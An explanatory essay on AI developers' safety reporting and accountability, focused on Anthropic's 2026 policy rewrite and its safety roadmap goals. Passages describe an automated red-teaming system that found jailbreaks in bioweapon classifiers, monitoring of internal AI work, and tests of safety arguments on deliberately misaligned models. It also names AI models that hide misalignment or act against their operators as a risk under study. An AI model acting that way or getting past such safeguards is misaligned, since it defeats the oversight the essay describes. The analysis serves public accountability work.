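# Public safety reporting by AI companies and the role of safety roadmaps in accountability

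## Safety reporting and accountability explained

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the dangers of those models and their efforts to reduce them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this, as do companies with less advanced models, such as Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The documents cover severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against the wishes of the people running it. Nearly all of this publishing was voluntary until recently, but laws in California and the European Union now require part of it.

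METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can misbehave inside the company. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy because most of the danger falls on the customer, but these risks can arise earlier. METR concludes that a developer imposing such risks owes the public an account of its precautions, and that independent experts should scrutinise those precautions.

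### The kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks, written before the company knows what its future models will be able to do. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, most of which follow a similar logic. The company names a capability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability, and it tightens security and restricts use when a model comes close to having it. Nine of the twelve also give conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight give conditions for halting its development.

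A company publishes a system card with a particular model, usually on or near the release date. The card describes the tests the company ran, the results, and the safeguards around the model.

In a risk report, a company considers its models together and argues for a conclusion about how much danger remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a given date, plus any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Including internal models partly addresses METR's complaint that a document tied to a release comes too late for dangers that arise in-house.

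A safety roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) hopes the list will work as a "forcing function", meaning a public date will push many departments to coordinate on work they might otherwise put off.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, explains that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm, so governments need incident reports to learn about the harms that occur once people are using a model.

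Frameworks and roadmaps set out what a company plans to do, while system cards, risk reports and incident reports describe what it did or found. Outsiders need both, the plan as a standard and the reports as evidence of whether the company met it. Without an earlier plan, the company can choose after the fact what to measure itself against. A report can also create new commitments. Anthropic's policy, for instance, commits it either to keep the safeguards it describes in a risk report or to report noteworthy changes later.

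### From voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies pledged to publish reports for all significant new public releases of models more powerful than those then available. Much of the later reporting stems from this pledge. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation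 on the same issues came into force. The text names no one to judge compliance and sets no penalty for a breach. Also in September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, building on a concept that METR had introduced earlier that year.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, and six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung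 Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Seoul text sets no consequence for failing to publish. After the summit, California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act turned some of the voluntary practice into legal duty.

### What accountability requires

A company can publish a great deal without being accountable for any of it. Mark Bovens drew this distinction for European Union institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and researchers who study algorithms now commonly borrow his model. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

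Under this definition, the forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, so an explanation addressed to the world at large does not qualify. An explanation that the actor was free to withhold does not qualify either. Some scholars would require only explanation and debate, but Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

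The definition allows accountability to take several forms. An actor can impose the obligation on itself, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Consequences can range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes a failing, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The definition therefore allows for voluntary reporting by AI companies. A company that binds itself to answer a named reviewer, and would suffer if the reviewer objected, is accountable to that reviewer even if no statute requires it to report.

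Openness alone does not amount to accountability. Bovens counts it as a prerequisite, since a forum needs information, but openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine that information. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe transparency in AI as necessary for accountability but often insufficient without some means of verification. They also report that some scholars worry companies and governments will settle for "transparency washing", disclosing more without changing their conduct.

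The web page for Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a notice from October 2024 about how well the company had followed the policy in its first year. Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and it had finished the latest round three days late. The company said the extra time had improved the tests, itself judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months in the new version of the policy.

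Anthropic did much of what Bovens asks for. It disclosed the lapse, explained it and justified it, and without the notice outsiders would probably never have heard of it. But the company also carried out the review, judged the lapse and chose the consequence, which was a looser rule. Readers who disagreed could say so in public, although Anthropic had no duty to reply.

Three days hardly matter, and six months may well be the better interval. More seriously, Anthropic admitted in the same notice that some of the evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so the results might have understated what the models could do. Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial understatement was low. It may have been right, but the notice didn't include enough information to confirm this.

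### Four questions for every case

Bovens's definition can be turned into a short set of questions to put to any safety document.

1. What exactly did the company promise or report? The wording often decides the matter. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article from 2025, describes how Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, despite the White House pledge. Defenders could reply that the pledge never required the report to appear alongside the model, and on the text they had a point.

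2. Could an outsider tell whether it is true? Anyone can compare a release date with a publication date. Very few people outside a company can check whether its tests were any good, or what lies behind a redaction. Outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

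3. Who judges? It may be the company, a reviewer it selects, a regulator, or whoever happens to read the document. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Where an outside evaluator does the grading, Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access the evaluator had, whether the company paid, and whether it restricted what the evaluator could disclose.

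4. What follows from failure? Possible answers include nothing at all, an embarrassing news story, a postponed deadline, a delayed release and a fine. By Bovens's standard the consequence does not have to happen, but it has to be a real possibility.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Outsiders have to trust a company to keep an exact promise if they cannot verify it, and an expert reviewer may change very little if the company can ignore the reviewer's objections without consequences.

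### Vague pledges and checkable ones

A pledge such as "We will strengthen monitoring" is too vague to hold a company to, because one extra log file would satisfy it and no failure would clearly break it. The company could instead pledge that by 1 July its automated monitoring will cover 95 per cent of the sessions in which AI agents work on its internal code, and that a named auditor will publish the figure. This hypothetical pledge has a measure, a threshold, a deadline and an auditor to check the result, so people outside the company could tell if it missed the target.

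Real goals tend to fall somewhere between the two. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal concerning jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It already paid outsiders to find them through a bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the goal as building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks in the company's defences against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the bounty participants together. The goal has a measure, a threshold and a date, but the comparison depends on whether the internal findings are "more substantial in aggregate", a judgement that Anthropic itself was to make in a report.

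Companies can also make their safety frameworks less precise when they revise them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI substantially accelerating AI research relative to the rates of 2020 to 2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version changed the baseline to "historical rates" and dropped the example. It also replaced the names of three internal councils involved in governance with "appropriate governance function". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed several commitments from "would" to "may" within six months.

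None of this proves that either company became less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a firm can simplify its public wording while improving its internal practice, and that some revisions correct badly set commitments. But they argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is improving its commitments or weakening them. They conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

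Companies have a respectable reason to avoid precise commitments. The science of testing AI models is young, and a number chosen today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic, for example, completed evaluations after its three-month deadline, and in its view, meeting the deadline would have meant rushed tests and worse information about the models. A less respectable reason is that vague promises are safer as long as critics go after visible failures. A company that names a figure and a date can be caught missing them, unlike a competitor that promises only to "strengthen monitoring".

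## Anthropic's safety roadmap and the policy change behind it

Anthropic's roadmap partly replaced an older, stricter promise. From September 2023 until February 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy made training and releasing models conditional on having safeguards ready. The February 2026 rewrite mostly removed that condition and replaced it with public goals and regular risk reports.

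### The promise before February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, followed the usual pattern of a safety framework. It paired each of several levels of ability, called capability thresholds, with the safeguards a model at that level would need. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological or chemical weapon. A model that crossed it needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). One part of ASL-3 guards against misuse by customers, and the other guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies, though not by a state that singles out Anthropic.

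The company also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless its tests showed that the model fell well short of it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to some of its models in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low.

If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model and substitute a weaker one or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights. Until ASL-3 security was in place, it would not train any model of equal or greater ability, and it would pause any training run that reached that level of ability. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

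The rules for more dangerous models were much less detailed. A model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, or dramatically speed up AI progress, would need ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified but promised to specify before training or deploying such a model. For a model that sped up AI progress, it had decided only that security must at least be able to stop a state from stealing the weights.

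A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces this clause to the first policy of 2023, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second policy widened it. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but many readers took it to be firm, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

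### Why Anthropic changed it

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it credited the old policy with some results. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would produce clear evidence of danger that it could show to governments and other companies. But its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, though the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.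 Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness.

Anthropic also doubted that it could reach the higher safety levels alone. It cited a study by the research institute RAND that describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

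The main justification in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is an argument about collective action, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company's precautions cannot settle how safe the world is.
2. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards, others may carry on without them.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
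4. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause at all.
5. So a company should not promise to keep the risk from its own models below a fixed level regardless of what its rivals do.

The opening premise is hard to dispute, but the argument depends mostly on the claim about losing the ability to do safety research, which is far less certain. That claim assumes that useful safety work requires a place at the frontier and that the world is better off with Anthropic there. Anthropic may be right about both, but it also has a commercial interest in believing them. The argument also largely assumes that everyone else would behave the same way whatever Anthropic did. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and could have spurred others to act on the collective problem.

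Even if the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't obviously follow. A footnote in the old policy already made an exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have kept the rule and waited to use the exception. Williams and Freund reject that option because it would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They would rather a company openly admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. But they also think a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

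### What version 3.0 put in its place

For each dangerous level of ability, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The old policy combined the two.

Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for the industry on AI that could help amateurs with known chemical or biological weapons. It commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own industry recommendation. The two differ more for AI that can automate or greatly accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that companies developing such AI make a strong argument that even groups backed by a leading state could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that they have controls their own chief executives could not bypass. Its plan for itself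 consists mostly of risk reports and roadmap goals, such as better monitoring of its internal work. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with less demanding ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The February change did not weaken any existing protection, but it did weaken what Anthropic had promised for later, more dangerous models.

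An appendix to the current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the appendix omits the case he considers most likely, a strong competitor with worse safety measures. The omission follows from Anthropic's collective-action argument, which is about that same case, but it means the remaining commitments apply when keeping them would hurt the company least.

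In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it.

### The roadmap's rules

Under the policy, the roadmap must set out concrete plans in four areas: security (preventing theft of the models and tampering with them), safeguards (defences against misuse), alignment (ensuring that the models themselves do not cause harm), and policy (proposals to governments). The goals should be "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic must report whether it meets them, set new ones when it does, and keep old versions of the roadmap available. Its risk reports must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed.

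The public sees a redacted version of the roadmap, while all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text. The Trust is an outside body that the board must consult on changes to the safety policy. Anthropic says it redacts details to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. These reasons are sensible, particularly for the security goals, but if Anthropic weakened a redacted detail, only people who can see the full text would know.

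Anthropic may change its goals. It promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, but allows changes that reflect a better understanding of how to reduce risk. Changes to the policy itself need the board's approval, but the policy does not name anyone who must approve a change to a goal.

Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals against which it will grade its own progress, and says they are "not hard commitments." The policy requires Anthropic to maintain a roadmap and report on it, but the company could miss every goal without breaking the policy, provided it reported the failures. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, in which the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures and does not judge the results.

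### The first goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026, some of which it has since completed, changed or retired.

| Goal | Area | Target date | What Anthropic set out to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moonshot" research projects | Security | 1 April 2026 | Choose and begin one to three unconventional security projects |
| Principles for data retention | Safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finish an internal report on how different rules for keeping customer data could improve its safeguards |
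| A roadmap for policymakers | Policy | 1 July 2026 | Publish proposals for regulation that tightens as the risks grow |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 | Check training data and model behaviour against its public account of how its model Claude should behave |
| World-class internal red-teaming | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together |
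| Fully automated attack investigations | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement |
| "Eyes on everything" | Several areas | 1 January 2027 | Move towards central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems |
| Levelling up across the board | Security | 1 July 2027 | Achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements |

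Anthropic also stated its confidence in meeting particular goals. It was highly confident that it would start the moonshot projects and finish the data report. It was moderately confident about the jailbreak goal, which it called a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. For the Constitution goal, it had high confidence in most of the planned assessments of Claude's behaviour, but only moderate confidence in the parts that relied on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), in keeping the public text up to date and in checking the training data. It gave no estimate for the policy goal.

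These estimates make the roadmap more useful to outsiders, since missing a goal the company was highly confident of meeting is a worse sign than missing a research target. They also indicate how ambitious each goal is. The two goals Anthropic was most confident of meeting were due about six weeks after it set them, and required it only to start some projects and write a report.

Other goals are ambitious but loosely worded. Almost any progress could count as "moving toward" a state in which AI monitors all important internal work. A goal of making a "strong majority" of a list of improvements is easier to check, at least for someone who can see the whole list.

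Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but the ones it names do not include the broad security improvements, which are due in July 2027. If AI does advance that quickly, the most powerful models might arrive some months before the company finishes the security work meant to protect them.

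### A "forcing function" and an example to others

Anthropic gives two reasons for publishing its roadmap. The first is to create a "forcing function" inside the company by putting departments that have to work together under the pressure of a public deadline. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. The second reason is to set an example for other developers, who Anthropic hopes "will take inspiration from these goals" and publish their own.

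Anthropic cites ASL-3 as evidence that the first purpose is realistic, and ASL-3 did lead it to build better defences. But the company built them under the old policy, which could have stopped a launch or a training run if they weren't ready. Their success shows that a public standard with a penalty can change what a company does, but it's weaker evidence that a public goal without a penalty can.

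Williams and Freund hope that competitors will copy Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports. They worry that some will copy only the weaker promises, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could now cite the policy change as a reason to drop their own commitments to pause. Mowshowitz expects commitments across the industry to weaken.

### Can a goal that a company may revise bind it?

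Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0, believes that the new design keeps what was valuable in the old one, including the pressure on the company to reduce risks. In his view, the threat of a pause mattered less than it seemed, and people acted because they knew that their leaders had publicly backed a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. He therefore thinks that a target just within reach can achieve more than an extreme one that nobody knows how to meet, and that a company that learns something new can shift its effort to where it does the most good.

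The defenders' strongest argument is that a company can be franker about danger when less depends on the answer. As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought enormous costs or even a pause. The policy was showing signs of strain by early 2026. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which AI could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Mowshowitz opposes most of the new policy, but he agrees that the risk reports will be more honest and complete because they do not automatically block anything.

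The same episode can also count against Anthropic. Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold, which the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed, and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts. He also relays another critic's argument that if a company cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, it has shown that self-governance does not work, even if it deserves some credit for noticing. Both readings fit the facts, because dropping the threshold removed the temptation to misjudge it but also the duty, once it was crossed, to argue in full that the company had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own to an acceptable level.

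Mowshowitz's most serious charge is that Anthropic broke its word. He argues that people relied on the earlier promises when they made important decisions, and he thinks *TIME* magazine was right to report the change as Anthropic dropping its "flagship safety pledge". The promise always came with an escape clause, and Anthropic always had the power to amend its policy, but this answers only part of the charge. The escape clause applied when another developer was creating a serious risk without proper safeguards, and it required Anthropic to warn about the risk. Anthropic did not invoke the clause. It used its ordinary power to rewrite the policy, which is broad enough to undo any promise in it. Anthropic has the same power over its new goals, so it's reasonable to trust them less. Williams and Freund understand why some people have lost trust, and think Anthropic can regain it only by following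 through.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy has no red lines, meaning no stated point at which Anthropic must stop. Many of its standards depend on whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that a danger is under control. Anthropic judges that argument for its own models, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually persuade itself. Anthropic replies that its earlier attempts to set red lines in advance produced thresholds it could not measure and lists of safeguards that were too rigid. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with the point that nobody can yet know where all the lines should be, and he recognises that giving a government the power to veto releases would carry its own dangers. But he considers the failure to name any line a bad sign. The policy's remaining commitments to delay come closest to red lines, but they depend on facts about competitors that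 Anthropic admits it will often be unable to establish.

According to Mowshowitz, the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic do what it had promised, however burdensome, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under the roadmap, Anthropic still has to disclose a missed goal, and anyone can compare the archived wording with the new. This may be enough for modest goals with clear tests, since a company that has named a date and a result will want to avoid the embarrassment of missing them. It is a weak restraint when a goal becomes burdensome. The rule against lowering a goal depends on Anthropic's motive, which outsiders can seldom determine. A company that drops a goal has usually done so partly because it learned something and partly because the work was too hard.

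The better reason for keeping the roadmap goals so soft is that a fixed target might turn out to be the wrong one. The collective-action argument is weaker because Anthropic chose goals it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, so it can't blame them if it falls short. Even with flexible goals, Anthropic could make firmer promises about effort. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the goals, or require its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Either would let the company change direction but prevent it from quietly giving up.

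Mowshowitz feared, among other things, that Anthropic would no longer even consider a pause once the policy stopped requiring it to prepare for one. He was wrong, at least about releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the danger of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The November pause shows that Anthropic was willing, but the old policy could also have required it to stop training, on conditions that anyone could read in advance.

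## What became of the roadmap's goals in 2026

By late October 2026, Anthropic had declared four of its eight original goals complete and retired a fifth, while the other three were still open. One completed goal, to start some unconventional security projects, had led to two more specific goals, which the company also declared met. Anthropic records changes on the roadmap page with a date and usually a reason, and it archives earlier wordings, so anyone can follow most goals from first version to last.

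As of 24 November, the newest entries in the record were from 19 October. Anthropic updated the web page for its wider safety policy on 2 December, but version 3.4, from July, was still in force.

| Goal | First target | Changes | Outcome | Judge and public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Declared complete on 2 April | Anthropic, which named the two projects |
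| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 (follow-on) | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical controls | Anthropic, in a short summary |
| Provable inference prototype (follow-on) | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | Declared achieved | Anthropic, in a short summary and a research post on the topic |
| Principles for data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Report finished on 29 March, no further goal set | Anthropic, with the report kept internal |
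| A roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic, pointing to its published framework |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Deadline for updating the public text reworded in July | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic, in a summary, system cards and risk reports |
| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic, with summary figures |
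| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Levelling up across the board | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | None yet |

On 19 October Anthropic also added two policy goals: a proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies (due 15 December) and a framework on the pace of AI development (due 15 January 2027).

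### The jailbreak contest

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weak points. Here the system was the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The February test was whether an internal method would produce findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the hundreds of people in the bug bounty. Anthropic wanted to prepare for attackers more capable than bounty hunters, including large teams working for states.

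Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions as the bounties and three generations of production classifiers. For each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier generation, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better on 23 pairs and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. According to the archive, Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

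This result looks strong, because the system had to beat whoever did best on each pair, which is much harder than beating a typical participant. It's safer to count the 24 pairs as eight independent tests, one per question, because an attack that works against one generation of classifier will often work against the next. If the system and the best human were evenly matched on every question, the system would win all eight only about once in 256 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The remaining doubts are about what Anthropic compared.

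An outsider can check the dates and the arithmetic, and can compare the result with the February wording, which shows two gaps. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. The goal also referred to the participants' collective abilities, and a contest between best entries doesn't measure how many different weaknesses each side found. If the participants found forty separate weaknesses and the system found one that was slightly better than any of theirs, the system would win the pairing even though the participants had taught Anthropic more about what to fix. Anthropic may have considered variety when it judged its findings more substantial overall, but the figures it released don't include it.

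Outsiders can't check some other things at all. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't explain how it scored the entries or whether the scorers knew which came from a person. It also didn't say whether the system's developers had practised on the same questions or learned from the human submissions, or how much computing power and inside access the system had. Inside access doesn't count against the goal, since Anthropic wanted an internal method and should use every advantage it has. But it does matter for the larger hope of staying ahead of states, because beating bounty hunters in a contest is weak evidence that Anthropic could stay ahead of a well-funded team. Anthropic said it would publish a longer blog post, which could answer most of these questions without describing any jailbreaks.

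A successful attack team also doesn't imply a strong defence. Within two days, an automated system matched or beat outsiders' best results from months of work against every generation of classifier compared. Somebody else could presumably build a similar system. Readers worried about biological weapons would most like to know whether the newer classifiers resisted attacks better than the older ones. Anthropic could have shown this with a simple rate for each generation, but it published only how the system's results compared with the outsiders'.

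### The retired goal on Claude's Constitution

The Constitution goal had more parts and a less tidy ending. By 1 October the company meant to do the following:

- keep the public text of the Constitution in step with the version it uses in training
- check a representative sample of its later-stage training data, and of the rewards it gives the model in training, against the text
- assess how its models behave, using interpretability as well as ordinary tests
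- "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models are safe, probably by trying its methods on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave

On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". By its own account, it had kept the public text up to date. Its automated behaviour assessments now use the Constitution as a core measure, and all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published findings in its risk reports, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had run the check on training data, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat found nothing either.

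Anthropic gave a clear verdict on the jailbreak goal, measured against the test it had set, but marked the Constitution goal "retired" without a clear verdict. It had done most of the work on the Constitution goal, fallen short on one part and dropped another after trying it, which could fairly count as a partial success or a partial miss. Its February confidence levels make the shortfall look a little worse because, on a plain reading, it had high confidence in the red-teaming it didn't finish. However, Anthropic had also warned in February that its exercises up to then were too limited to count as thorough.

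The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why the unfinished part matters. One step in its argument that the models don't have severe hidden misalignment rests on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. Anthropic concludes from this evidence only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from several kinds of evidence together that it is "very unlikely". More red-teaming might have strengthened that step or exposed a problem with it.

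Dropping the check on training data is easier to defend. If a process keeps duplicating other reviews, the staff time is probably better spent elsewhere, and Anthropic did repeat the check after it stopped running it routinely. The check found nothing, which is decent evidence that it wasn't worth the staff time but weak evidence that the training data is fine, because the process may have missed violations. Anthropic could test this by planting known violations in the data and counting how many the process catches, but its explanation doesn't include such a test. The process was also aimed at egregious violations that Claude could detect, so it was unlikely to find subtle ones.

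The retirement also removed some next steps Anthropic had planned in February, including extending the work to every model it used for high-stakes purposes, even models it used only internally to evaluate others. The remaining promise is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would be most effective for alignment and will publish more.

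The policy requires the roadmap to contain concrete plans for alignment, but since 19 October the roadmap has had no dated goal under its alignment heading. The open goal on monitoring internal work does overlap with the subject. Version 3.4 of the policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the company's plans. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, but the corresponding goal in the roadmap has been retired.

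Anthropic is still putting resources into alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining (the first main stage of building a model) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

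That is a bigger step than most of the roadmap's goals, and it wasn't on the roadmap, so the goals are evidently a poor guide to how much safety work Anthropic is doing. A goal could still have been useful here, because roadmap goals are supposed to replace standards like "satisfied" with ones that outsiders can check.

### The security projects

In April, Anthropic chose two projects for the first moonshot goal. Only one came from its February list of candidates, which had also included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and an early assessment of AI tools for security.

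That project was a mock secure research environment, a very small-scale simulation of how the company would work under extreme security. The full project was to include isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and equally strict physical controls. Phase 1, due on 15 May, consisted only of an inventory of the components Anthropic would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

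Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to put the people and money into its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The change extended the task from six weeks to six months, though this was still just within the time the February wording had allowed each project to produce a working answer to its main questions.

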